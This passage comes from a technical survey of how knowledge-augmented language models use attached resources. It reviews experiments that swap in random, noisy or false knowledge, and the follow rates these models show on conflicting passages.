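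Cao and colleagues treat this as information leakage and set FewRel apart from their general conclusion. That makes sense when testing a model's usefulness, since the vectors were built from the same facts as the labels. But FewRel is the most informative task in the study for determining where answers come from. It shows that altering the resource lowers the score when the resource holds the answer and the model uses it. It also shows how little ERNIE depends on the vectors when it can work out the relation from the sentence instead. Different-type substitution lowers the classifier's score by 52 points but ERNIE's by only 3.3.

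### Random facts and random numbers

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, asked whether the knowledge has to be relevant to the text at all. They took ERNIE, KnowBert and three similar models that had already completed their main training. K-BERT inserts triples into the sentence, LUKE adds Wikipedia entities to the input, and KeBioLM uses vectors from a medical knowledge base. Each model computes an answer *y* from a text *x* and a piece of knowledge *k*:

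$$y=f(x,k)$$

During fine-tuning and testing, the researchers supplied either the knowledge that matched the text, a random entry from the same resource, or Gaussian noise (random numbers). They ran each version five times. The table gives some of the averages, mostly F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Model | Task | No resource | Matching | Random | Noise |
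|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Types of entities (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| K-BERT | Names in medical records | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| LUKE | Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KeBioLM | Names of diseases | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
| KnowBert | Word meanings (WiC), accuracy | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |

Models trained with matching and random knowledge generally scored within a point of each other on 12 datasets, and those trained with random numbers did about as well. For ERNIE and LUKE, the paper's comparison with noise repeats the matching scores under the label "random", but the gaps are so small that this hardly affects the comparison. Some results are too noisy to show much. On TACRED, ERNIE averaged 63.79 with matching knowledge and 63.73 with random knowledge, but the standard deviation was 3.6 points, and both averages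 are below the 66.00 that ERNIE's developers had reported for plain BERT.

FewRel was again the exception. ERNIE scored 87.87 with matching vectors and 85.62 with random ones, and plain BERT scored 84.89. Replacing the matching vectors with random ones removed about three quarters of ERNIE's lead over BERT. Fu and colleagues give the same explanation as Cao and colleagues, that the difference between two entity vectors can reveal the label.

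Two versions of a model can have the same average score and still answer different questions correctly, so Fu and colleagues compared individual predictions. They gave a single trained ERNIE the same test sentences twice, once with matching entities and once with random ones. Its weights were fixed, so it could not have adapted to the random entities. On TACRED, more than 99.6 percent of its predictions were identical. The entity vectors it received at test time therefore had almost no influence on its predictions, at least on this task.

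This study did not include LAMA. Its tasks were finding names, classifying entities and relations, comparing word meanings and answering questions about a passage, and in each of them the input text provides most of the information needed for the answer. LAMA's questions don't provide that information, so a model could ignore its entity vectors on TACRED and still use them to predict where Dante was born.

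The study also began after the models' main training, so whatever ERNIE had already absorbed from true vectors was still in its weights when the researchers switched to random ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about knowledge that enters the weights earlier, and Fu and colleagues note that injecting knowledge at that stage has had some success.

### Why random knowledge can do as well as real knowledge

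The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the resource. ERNIE's unchanged predictions on TACRED fit this explanation well, since the contents of the vectors make no difference if the network gives them almost no weight.

A model may also be able to use a resource but not need it for the task. BERT's results on Natural Questions are an example, since the right document was already in the input. One way to check is to test the resource on its own, as Cao and colleagues did for FewRel with their nearest-neighbour classifier. If the resource alone can't beat chance, a null result doesn't show whether the model would use it for something else.

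Neither of these explains why models trained with random knowledge or noise often score higher than the model without a resource. Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra input acts as a regulariser, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training examples and so helps it with new ones. On Open Entity, they compared ERNIE's loss on its training examples with its loss on examples held back from training. Matching knowledge, random knowledge and noise all narrowed the gap. They call this hypothesis "perhaps wild" and only one of several possibilities.

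*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports a similar effect of random input in pretraining. Language models with noise mixed into their training data predicted text from Wikipedia and scientific papers better than a model trained on clean data. The noise carried no facts, so added knowledge can't explain the improvement.

The lead of ERNIE and the others could have a simpler explanation, though. The scores without a resource come from earlier papers and other networks, so extra training or a better base model (RoBERTa in LUKE's case) could account for the difference, as in the LAMA comparisons. Fine-tuning the same ERNIE with its vectors switched off would help show whether the vectors contribute.

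Apparent benefits of noise can also come from the test conditions. Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents to a prompt, alongside the document containing the answer, could raise accuracy by up to 35 percent. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *The Powerless Noise* with the original set-up, which used older models, asked for at most five tokens and cut answers off after 15. They then used each model's proper prompt format, dropped the request for very short answers and allowed 100 tokens. Accuracy without the random documents improved, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several newer models and shrank for Llama 3. Many of the original errors were truncated or malformed answers.

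### A smaller graph as a remedy

Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treat knowledge as noise because there is too much of it and it is too complicated. To test this, they added Wikidata triples to the text that BERT-base reads and varied their number. The advantage of matching triples over random ones shrank as they added more triples.

They then replaced the facts with a much smaller set of concepts, drawn from Wikidata's entity types and the 117,000 concepts in WordNet. For example, a sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat comes with the note "Grumpy Cat cat animal".

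| Task | Plain BERT | Matching concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 66.54 | 61.04 |
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.47 | 75.09 |

Matching concepts now beat random ones by 3.9 points on FewRel, compared with 2.3 for ERNIE's vectors. The gap widened because random concepts pulled the score below that of plain BERT, though Fu and colleagues regard it as a sign that pruning works. Matching concepts improved on plain BERT by 2.5 points, slightly less than the 3.0 points that ERNIE gained from its large graph. The model evidently uses the concepts, but they don't help it more than the vectors helped ERNIE. On TACRED, the gap is unreliable because the scores with random concepts had a standard deviation of 8.8 points.

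In a trial on 50 sentences from TACRED, ChatGPT got 44 right with the entities' titles alone, 44 with Wikidata triples and 46 with concepts. The two-sentence difference could be chance, and the trial included no random concepts for comparison.

### The same controls on larger models

Both teams left out the largest models because they required too much computation. Methods that need less computation train only a small addition to a large model. In *KnowLA*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) used one of these methods to repeat the random-vector control on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They froze the model and inserted a layer that mixes in TransE vectors for the entities in a question. They then trained this layer and a small set of extra weights on 52,000 instruction-response examples. The first two tests in the table ask factual questions without supplying a document, so they are closer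 to LAMA than the tasks Fu and colleagues used.

| Entity vectors | WebQuestionsSP | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.55 | 68.70 | 56.92 |
| Random | 67.68 | 69.34 | 57.49 |
| Wikidata | 67.49 | 68.92 | 57.90 |
| WordNet | 67.43 | 69.27 | 58.07 |
| ConceptNet | 68.12 | 69.40 | 58.39 |

On both factual tests, random vectors score slightly higher than vectors from Wikidata, the only one of the three graphs that consists mainly of facts about people, places and works. ConceptNet does best on TriviaQA with a gain of 0.70 points, but random vectors gain 0.64. On CommonsenseQA, where the model chooses between given options, all three graphs beat random vectors, though by less than a point. The differences are small and the table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the ranking may not be reliable. The extra trainable weights don't explain the gains on the factual tests,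 because doubling those weights without adding any vectors lowered both scores.

One of their examples shows how a graph can improve an answer it doesn't contain. Asked what the snark turns into in Lewis Carroll's poem, the model without vectors listed a dragon, a rhinoceros and other animals. With ConceptNet's vectors, it gave the correct answer, a boojum. Luo and colleagues found no entry for "boojum" in ConceptNet, so the word must have come from Llama 2's weights. They conclude that the added layer can activate knowledge the model already has. Since random vectors also raise the score on TriviaQA, some of this activation may not require a graph.

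More recent studies usually put the altered graph in the prompt instead of training with it. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) asked three models to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery research. Each problem came with its own small graph, a random graph, a graph with shuffled relations or no graph. They measured what share of the graph's terms appeared in the proposal. Replacing the random graph with the real one raised this share by 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.01 for Mistral 7B. So a result like Fu and colleagues' may hold for one model and not for another. Even without a graph, the proposals contained a substantial part of what the real graph would have supplied. However, the task has no single correct answer, and a model can repeat a graph's terms without taking a fact from it.

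Vectors remain harder for large models to use flexibly. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined six models that receive a graph as vectors in the prompt and use it to sort items such as research papers into categories. The study changed the instruction rather than the graph. When asked for the least likely category, a model called LLaGA repeated its original answer in about 97 percent of the cases it had first got right. The vectors held relevant information and received attention in every layer, but the model had learned to produce only one kind of output from them. High accuracy with a graph attached may therefore reflect a response pattern learned in training more than an ability to look things up.

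Most of these experiments measure how far a score falls, not how often the model learns the false fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) measures the latter, using a strict count. The study took 20 entities that are the correct answers to a set of factual questions. In half of each entity's training examples, it replaced the correct answer with the same wrong entity each time. It then fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with one billion parameters, and counted an answer as false knowledge only if it matched the planted entity in all five test runs. The rate was 0.091 for planted answers and 0.293 for true ones, although the training examples were evenly split. Pythia's earlier training data probably included many of the true facts, which would give them an advantage over the planted ones.

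## Changing the resource when the question is asked

A model that trains on false facts can adapt to them. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the resource only when they ask the question. They replace a document, a whole index, a memory entry or a graph edge, then measure accuracy and the follow rate.

In *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, Zhang (2024) gave an older GPT-3.5 model 100 multiple-choice science questions along with the facts needed to answer them. The model got 97 right. Zhang then replaced the correct answer in those facts with one of the wrong options, and the model chose the planted option 75 times and the original answer 20 times. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so nearly all of the 75 planted answers must be due to the altered facts.

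This test requires a resource that can be replaced, which rules out models such as KEPLER and K-Adapter, whose added knowledge is in the weights. Fu and colleagues replaced ERNIE's vectors at test time, but a vector doesn't contain an answer in words that the model could repeat. Retrieved documents and written-out triples do, so it is possible to measure a follow rate, meaning how often the model gives the answer in the changed resource.

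### Passages for LAMA questions

A year after introducing LAMA, several of its creators used this approach in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). They left BERT-large unchanged and placed one of four kinds of passage beside each cloze question. The relevant passage was the Wikipedia snippet that LAMA stores with the fact. The retrieved passage was the first paragraph found by the search component of DrQA, a question-answering system. The generated passage was five sentences that a language model wrote on the question. The adversarial passage was a snippet about a different subject, with the same relation but another answer. The table gives P@1 in percent.

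| Questions | No passage | Adversarial | Generated | Retrieved | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, dates of birth only | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 43.1 | 98.1 |
| Google-RE, all | 10.5 | 9.5 | 5.3 | 40.8 | 78.0 |
| T-REx | 32.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 | 43.1 | 62.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | 17.4 | 15.8 | 34.3 | 61.7 |

The passages' contribution is clearest for dates of birth. BERT can rarely recall or guess these, so almost all of the 98.1 percent must come from the passages. The contribution is less clear on T-REx, because BERT already answers about a third of the questions without a passage.

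The adversarial passages lowered BERT's score on T-REx by only half a point. This is weak evidence that BERT ignores the resource, because the passages are about a different subject and don't contradict the true answer. BERT also has a way to detect that they are irrelevant. It was originally trained partly to judge whether one piece of text follows another, and its input marks where the first piece ends. On T-REx it classed 90 percent of the retrieved passages as belonging with the question, but only 14 percent of the adversarial ones. When Petroni and colleagues joined the passage and question into a single piece, the adversarial passages lowered the average score by 12.4 points. The effect of an irrelevant passage therefore depended largely on whether the input marked it as separate from the question.

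Cao and colleagues, who also hid the subjects of LAMA questions in the same study, repeated the retrieval experiment on T-REx and split the questions by whether the paragraph contained the answer.

| Retrieved paragraph | Share of questions | P@1 without it | P@1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 45.3% | 34.8 | 64.1 |
| Does not contain it | 54.7% | 25.4 | 23.3 |

Adding the full paragraphs raised the overall score from 30.4 to 41.4, and the whole gain came from paragraphs that contained the answer. When Cao and colleagues blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in a paragraph, the score was still 35.7, so almost half of the gain survived. They also tested whether BERT could restore the blanked-out answer from the rest of the paragraph. The paragraph raised accuracy on the original question from 39.6 to 60.8 percent when BERT could restore the answer, but only from 28.8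 to 35.8 percent when it couldn't.

### Is "leakage" a fault?

Cao and colleagues call these effects explicit and implicit answer leakage and count them against BERT, which is fair because they were asking whether BERT by itself is a reliable store of facts. But developers attach passages to a model so that it can find answers in them. If the paragraph states the answer and BERT gets the question right only with the paragraph, the resource is working as intended. The only mistake would be to report the resulting score as a measure of the facts BERT stores.

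The implicit cases are harder to classify. Suppose a paragraph about Dante has "Florence" blanked out but still says that his home city lies on the Arno. BERT can use that clue only if its weights associate the Arno with Florence, so the answer would come partly from the paragraph and partly from the weights. But BERT may already have known the birthplace and needed no help. The scores are consistent with this, since even without a paragraph BERT scored 39.6 percent on the restorable questions and 28.8 percent on the others. Removing the paragraph would still change many of these answers, so they depend on the resource even though it never states them.

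### Swapping a whole source

A researcher can also exchange one genuine source for another instead of inventing false passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using the system that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. They built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018, and listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. They then asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

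| Index | Names the 2016 leader | Names the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

If the model had answered from its weights, the two rows would look alike. This is some of the best evidence that a model uses its resource, because both indexes consist of ordinary documents without awkward edits. The 12 percent may come from the weights, or from 2018 articles that still mention the previous leader. However, training text is likely to contain conflicting answers about who holds an office that has just changed hands, so the resource may override the weights more easily there than it would for Dante's birthplace.

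On Natural Questions, the same system also answered correctly in 11.8 percent of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. A single output can draw on both the documents and text statistics. When the model wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one particular document to begin the title of each novel, but not to finish it. Given only "The Sun", the same generator completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* without any documents.

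Kaur, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) built LM-CORE, a comparable system for graphs. It finds the names in a question, ranks the graph's triples about them by similarity to the question, and adds the top eight to the input as text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to fill in names in Wikipedia sentences with such triples in the input. They then examined 100 LAMA questions that the system got wrong and found that YAGO, the public graph it used, lacked the fact needed for 41 of them. After they added the missing facts, the model answered 36 of the 41 correctly without retraining.

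The model had failed on all 41 before, so adding the new triples clearly made the difference. But the triples were true, and may only have helped the model produce facts it had already partly learned in training. Adding false triples instead would have ruled out that explanation and produced a follow rate.

In a separate control, Kaur and colleagues gave the RoBERTa version of LM-CORE random triples. Its score on the whole of LAMA fell from 41.7 to 19.5, close to plain RoBERTa's 20.5. This loss is far bigger than ERNIE's after training on mostly false vectors. The paper concludes that LM-CORE "exclusively accesses external knowledge" when it answers correctly. That claim is too strong, because the model keeps about half of its full score when the triples are random.

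LM-CORE also does well on LAMA-UHN, the test that leaves out helpful names. The version built on BERT and YAGO rose from 39.6 on LAMA to 41.3 on LAMA-UHN, as one would expect of a model that looks facts up, while BERT-base fell from 24.7 to 18.7. On dates of birth, this version scored 64.4 percent, while a version that used an extract of Wikidata with no dates scored 0.7 percent. The two were trained separately, so this isn't a pure swap, but it is hard to see what besides the graph could produce such a gap.

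### Graphs with every edge changed

Models that read a graph through a separate network give less clear results. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) trained two such models, RN and MHGRN, with the original ConceptNet, then froze them and changed the graph at test time. Both models combine BERT-base with a network that processes the part of the graph related to the question and a possible answer. The multiple-choice questions cover common sense or elementary science. The table gives accuracy in percent.

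| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT-base only) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Every relation replaced by an unlikely one | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
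| Graph network's output set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the models with a graph beat BERT-base by five or six points, but deleting nearly the whole graph lowers their scores by at most 0.4 points. More than half of the lead remains even when the graph network's output is replaced with zeros. So most of the lead can't come from facts looked up in the graph. Perhaps training alongside a graph network improved the other parts of the model, but the experiment doesn't test this.

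CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet, gives the opposite result. Replacing the relations or deleting the edges removes the entire lead, so here the models do use the graph.

Raman and colleagues also trained a program to replace relations so that the triples became implausible while accuracy stayed high. For example, it changed (print, antonym, handwritten) to (print, not desires, handwritten). With this nonsensical graph, the models kept about half of their lead on CommonsenseQA. The connections between entities can't explain this on their own, because the simpler replacement of relations also left them intact, yet the models lost their lead. The relation labels evidently matter to these models, but not only through their ordinary meaning. None of the altered graphs was designed to support a particular wrong answer, so the study measured accuracy but not a follow rate.

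### Replacing one name in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, developed a method that does yield a follow rate. They took questions whose answer is a name, date or number, and replaced the answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. A passage on the First World War then says that the United States declared war on Taiwan. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

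$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and $p_s$, the follow rate, is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers. A model that gives 20 original answers, 50 substitutes and 30 others has a ratio of 29 percent, although it follows the passage only half the time.

The actual results were close to those invented numbers. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models to answer questions from one retrieved passage, then tested them. The model trained on Natural Questions usually gave the substitute answer in no more than half of cases, and gave the original answer in up to 20 percent. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer in up to 75 percent of cases. Many of the remaining answers matched neither source. For example, one altered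 passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

Much of this reliance on memorized answers came from the fine-tuning. For the Natural Questions model, the ratio was 29.5 percent on questions it had trained on, but 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers hadn't occurred in that training. The ratio also rose with model size, from below 15 percent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent at 11 billion, on questions like those in the training set. Models trained with poorly matched passages relied on memory more, which makes sense if the passages often lacked the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 29.5 percent to 2.6 percent. A follow rate measured on one trained model may therefore not apply to another that uses the same documents.

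Giving the substitute also doesn't prove that the model understood the passage. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues edited passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the edits and still produced a plausible name from the text. A model that picks any suitable name from its passage would have a high follow rate too.

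Replacing a single name can leave a passage that reads oddly. Longpre and colleagues judged 84 percent of these passages fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that models readily switch to the answer in a contradicting text when that text is coherent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. The passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 models tested, with a median rise in probability of 0.19. Researchers now often check altered texts before using them. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) kept a pair of texts only if a second model answered "correctly" from both the original and the altered version.

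### Follow rates of recent models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tests current models under the widest range of conditions. It uses 450 questions from PopQA, each with one sentence that states a false answer. In the table, "after its own answer" means the model first answered without the sentence and was then shown it as a new, conflicting source. The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions. All figures are percentages.

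| Model | Correct with no sentence | Follows the sentence alone | Follows it after its own answer | Follows it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

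When the prompt contains only the sentence and the question, most of the models repeat the sentence's false answer almost every time, whether or not the subject is well known. The subject's popularity matters more once a model has committed to an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence on 94.6 percent of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0 percent of those about famous ones. The training text had an influence all along, but the simpler prompt didn't reveal it.

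In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) come close to measuring all four quantities needed to trace an answer to its source. They asked models about news events with no passage, with a passage supporting the correct answer, and with a fluent passage supporting a false one. The standard prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. A second prompt, "Verify", told them to check the passage first but to treat it as the main basis for the answer. The figures below are percentages for 1,827 events from before the models' training cutoffs.

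| Model | Correct with no passage | Correct with true passage | Follows false passage, standard prompt | Follows false passage, "Verify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 92.3 | 42.7 | 74.8 |
| o4-mini | 62 | 85.8 | 33.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60 | 84.2 | 82.1 | 91.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53 | 82.9 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 41 | 77.4 | 79.9 | 86.8 |

Asking the models to check the passage made all five more likely to repeat the passage's false answer. o4-mini knew whom Joe Biden had nominated as health secretary in December 2020, and kept its answer when a false passage named Julian Castro. With the "Verify" prompt, it answered Castro. Lai and Huang attribute much of the rise to the instruction to prioritize the passage. In a further test on later events, that instruction alone raised the follow rate, and adding a check lowered it, though only slightly for o4-mini. The prompts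 also differ in other wording, so this test doesn't fully isolate the cause.

GPT-5.1 gave 552 answers that were correct with the standard prompt but false with the "Verify" prompt. When a third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, 546 of these became correct again. A model that follows a false passage may therefore still have the true answer in its weights. The follow rate measures which source the model uses under a given instruction, and for o4-mini it can be 34 or 87 percent.

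Written-out triples seem to work much like sentences. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had recent models turn true and false triples about Czech and Slovak subjects into text. A judge model, Kimi K3, rated the texts for false triples only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those for true ones. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a difference three to four times as large, so the size of this small effect is uncertain.

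Models do much worse when they have to combine a changed fact with something they already know. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then asked whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. On such yes-or-no questions, both models scored close to 50 percent, about chance, compared with 90 percent or more when the premise agreed with what they knew. Correcting a fact in a graph should therefore change the model's direct answer, but may not change its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

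### When the document and the weights agree

These follow rates all come from questions where the document contradicts the model's weights, but in ordinary use the two usually agree. A model that repeats nearly every false sentence in the document probably uses the true ones too, but it might equally answer from its weights when the two agree and use the document only when they conflict. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to test facts newer than the training text, which the model could not have learned in training. Measurements inside the network can also sometimes show which source the model used, even when both give the same answer.

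A low follow rate is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1 followed fewer than half of the false passages under the standard prompt, but it must have used some passages, since true ones raised its accuracy by 14 points.

A model can also reject a false statement without remembering the correct fact. One sentence in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama 4 rejected it, but could have done so without knowing who Paul's father is. Longpre and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced a date or number with a name. Their model returned to the original answer at least 83 percent of the time.

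*Task Matters* (2025) offers a way to separate the effects of memory and plausibility. It pairs each question with two contradicting passages, one believable and one that a model has rewritten to be far-fetched. Other models check that the rewritten passage is implausible. If a model rejects only the far-fetched passage, the rejection is little evidence of whether it remembers the true answer.

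## Facts that only one source can supply

Researchers can test where a model gets its answers by asking about facts that only the attached resource or only the model's weights can supply. A correct answer then indicates which source the model used, without the conflict created when a document contradicts the weights.

A simple inequality shows the advantage. Let $A_R$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly with the resource, $A_0$ the share it answers correctly without it, and $D$ the share it answers correctly only with it. Then

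$$A_R-A_0\;\le\;D\;\le\;A_R$$

Suppose a model gets 50 percent of questions right with a graph and 30 percent without it. The share it answers correctly from the graph could be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. If the model gets only 1 percent right without the graph, the range shrinks to between 49 and 50 percent. The width of the range equals the score without the graph, which measures the leak, or the share of supposedly single-source questions the model can answer some other way.

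### Facts newer than the training text

A model can't have learned a fact that nobody had written down when its training ended. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, used such facts to test a version of BERT with a searchable store of Wikipedia text. To build the store, they hid one word at a time, had BERT compute a vector for the surrounding context, and saved the vector with the hidden word. When a question arrives, a keyword search selects up to three articles, and the system finds the 128 saved contexts in them that are closest to the question. The words saved with those contexts receive probabilities according to their closeness, and the system mixes these with BERT's own:

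$$P(w)=0.3\,P_{\text{store}}(w)+0.7\,P_{\text{BERT}}(w)$$

For Hans Gefors's birthplace, BERT gave Oslo the highest probability, 0.22, followed by Copenhagen and Bergen. The store gave Stockholm a probability of almost 1. Mixing the two lowered Oslo to 0.15 and put Stockholm first with 0.36. BERT's predictions were apparently based on the name, which suggests Scandinavia, and the store supplied the city.

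For the test of new facts, Kassner and Schütze collected 34,637 Wikidata triples from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's training, and added them to the store. The table gives P@1 in percent. The last column applies the inequality above.

| Questions | BERT alone | Store alone | Both | Correct only with the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 9.8 | 51.1 | 48.6 | 38.8 to 48.6 |
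| T-REx | 29.1 | 34.4 | 38.7 | 9.6 to 38.7 |
| Pages from 2020 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 27.1 | 8.3 to 27.1 |

BERT alone scored 18.8 percent on facts from new Wikipedia pages, almost two thirds of its score on T-REx. Kassner and Schütze attribute this to guessing, which is plausible because a person's name can suggest a language or nationality even if the person only recently became famous. But some new pages are about long-dead people, and BERT's training data may have included some of the same facts from elsewhere in Wikipedia.

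Despite this large leak, the test provides some evidence about the store. The store added 8.3 points on the new facts and 9.6 on T-REx, so its benefit hardly depended on whether BERT had already trained on the page. If the store had mainly helped BERT recall half-learned facts, it should have helped much less with the new ones.

Newer models leak in the same way, as OLMo 2 did on Ye and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about events after the model's release. Asking the questions without answer options would probably reduce the leak.

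Facts that are new to one model may also not be new to later ones. As Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds*, the designers of MuSiQue, a test from 2021, intended its questions to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B scores over 26 percent on them without that text. A team that tests a newer model on an old set of facts therefore has to repeat the run without the resource.

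### Invented people and worlds

Invented facts avoid the problem of dates. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a fictional population with family trees, friendships, jobs and hobbies. It describes each person in a short article and produces questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" A logic program works out every correct answer. Because the generator can produce a new population for each evaluation, a model trained on one population learns no facts about the next.

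With 50 people, all the articles fit into the prompt, and GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 50.7 when it also saw worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. With 5,000 people, the articles no longer fit. GPT-4o then scored 10.1 when a search component supplied four articles at the start, and 36.9 when the model could search repeatedly. A question about a friend's nephew requires several articles, and a single search often misses some of them, so the score of 10.1 doesn't show that GPT-4o ignored the articles it received.

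Models can also guess some facts about invented people. In PhantomWiki, first names follow gender and surnames follow families, so a question about someone's brother narrows down the answer. The question "How many brothers does David have?" is even easier to guess, because a small number will often be right. Jobs and hobbies are harder, since the generator draws them at random from more than 300 jobs and more than 600 hobbies. Gong and colleagues gave the models the articles or a way to search them in every run, so the scores don't measure how often models could guess correctly without them. They leave testing the design's resistance to memorization for future work.

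A low score in an invented world is also hard to interpret on its own, because the questions may be difficult. Gu and colleagues therefore built two worlds that differ only in their names and dates. They took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata and renamed the entities, changing Geoffrey Hinton to Caleb Ardent and Toronto to Metrovale. They kept related names consistent, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale, and shifted all dates by the same number of years. A language model wrote 6,290 documents about the invented world, and the researchers put the real names back to produce a matching set about the real world.

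They also tried to choose new names that didn't hint at the old ones. Renaming Tokyo to Torioka, for example, would still suggest Japan. They left out measurements such as the height of a mountain, because a peak of 8,848 metres is recognizable as Everest under any name.

The table shows GPT-5-mini's scores on 1,200 questions that each combine several facts. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

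| Documents available | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| All the necessary ones, among ten | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Results of one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Results of repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |

The first row shows that the renaming worked. Without documents, GPT-5-mini could answer almost none of the questions about the invented world, so nearly all of its 90.1 points in the second row must depend on the documents. The documents cannot have merely helped the model recall something it had learned in training.

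With the necessary documents in the prompt, the model did slightly better on invented names than on real ones. Three other models did between 4.9 and 10.3 points better on the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real world interfered with the models' use of the documents. Scoring by word overlap may also contribute, since a model loses points when it answers with a familiar variant of a real name.

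Much of the 25-point gap in the third row was there before the search. Compared with the run without documents, one search added 28.2 points in the real world and 24.2 in the invented one, so documents contributed a similar amount in both. The search also worked less well in the invented world, where it found 45 percent of the necessary documents, against 56 percent in the real one. The search system used GPT-5-mini to index the documents, so the model's familiarity with real names may have helped the search too. The gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-5-mini still took half of its real-world score from its weights after the search.

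### Facts inserted into the training text

Researchers can also make the weights the only source of a fact. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models on the models' usual text, with these passages inserted. Some models were trained on a passage once, some on ten identical copies, and others on ten paraphrases. The repetitions were 100 training steps apart.

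After each step, the researchers measured the log probability $\ell$ of a missing phrase, for instance "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about political reform on Mars. They then calculated how much of the improvement remained *t* steps after its last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

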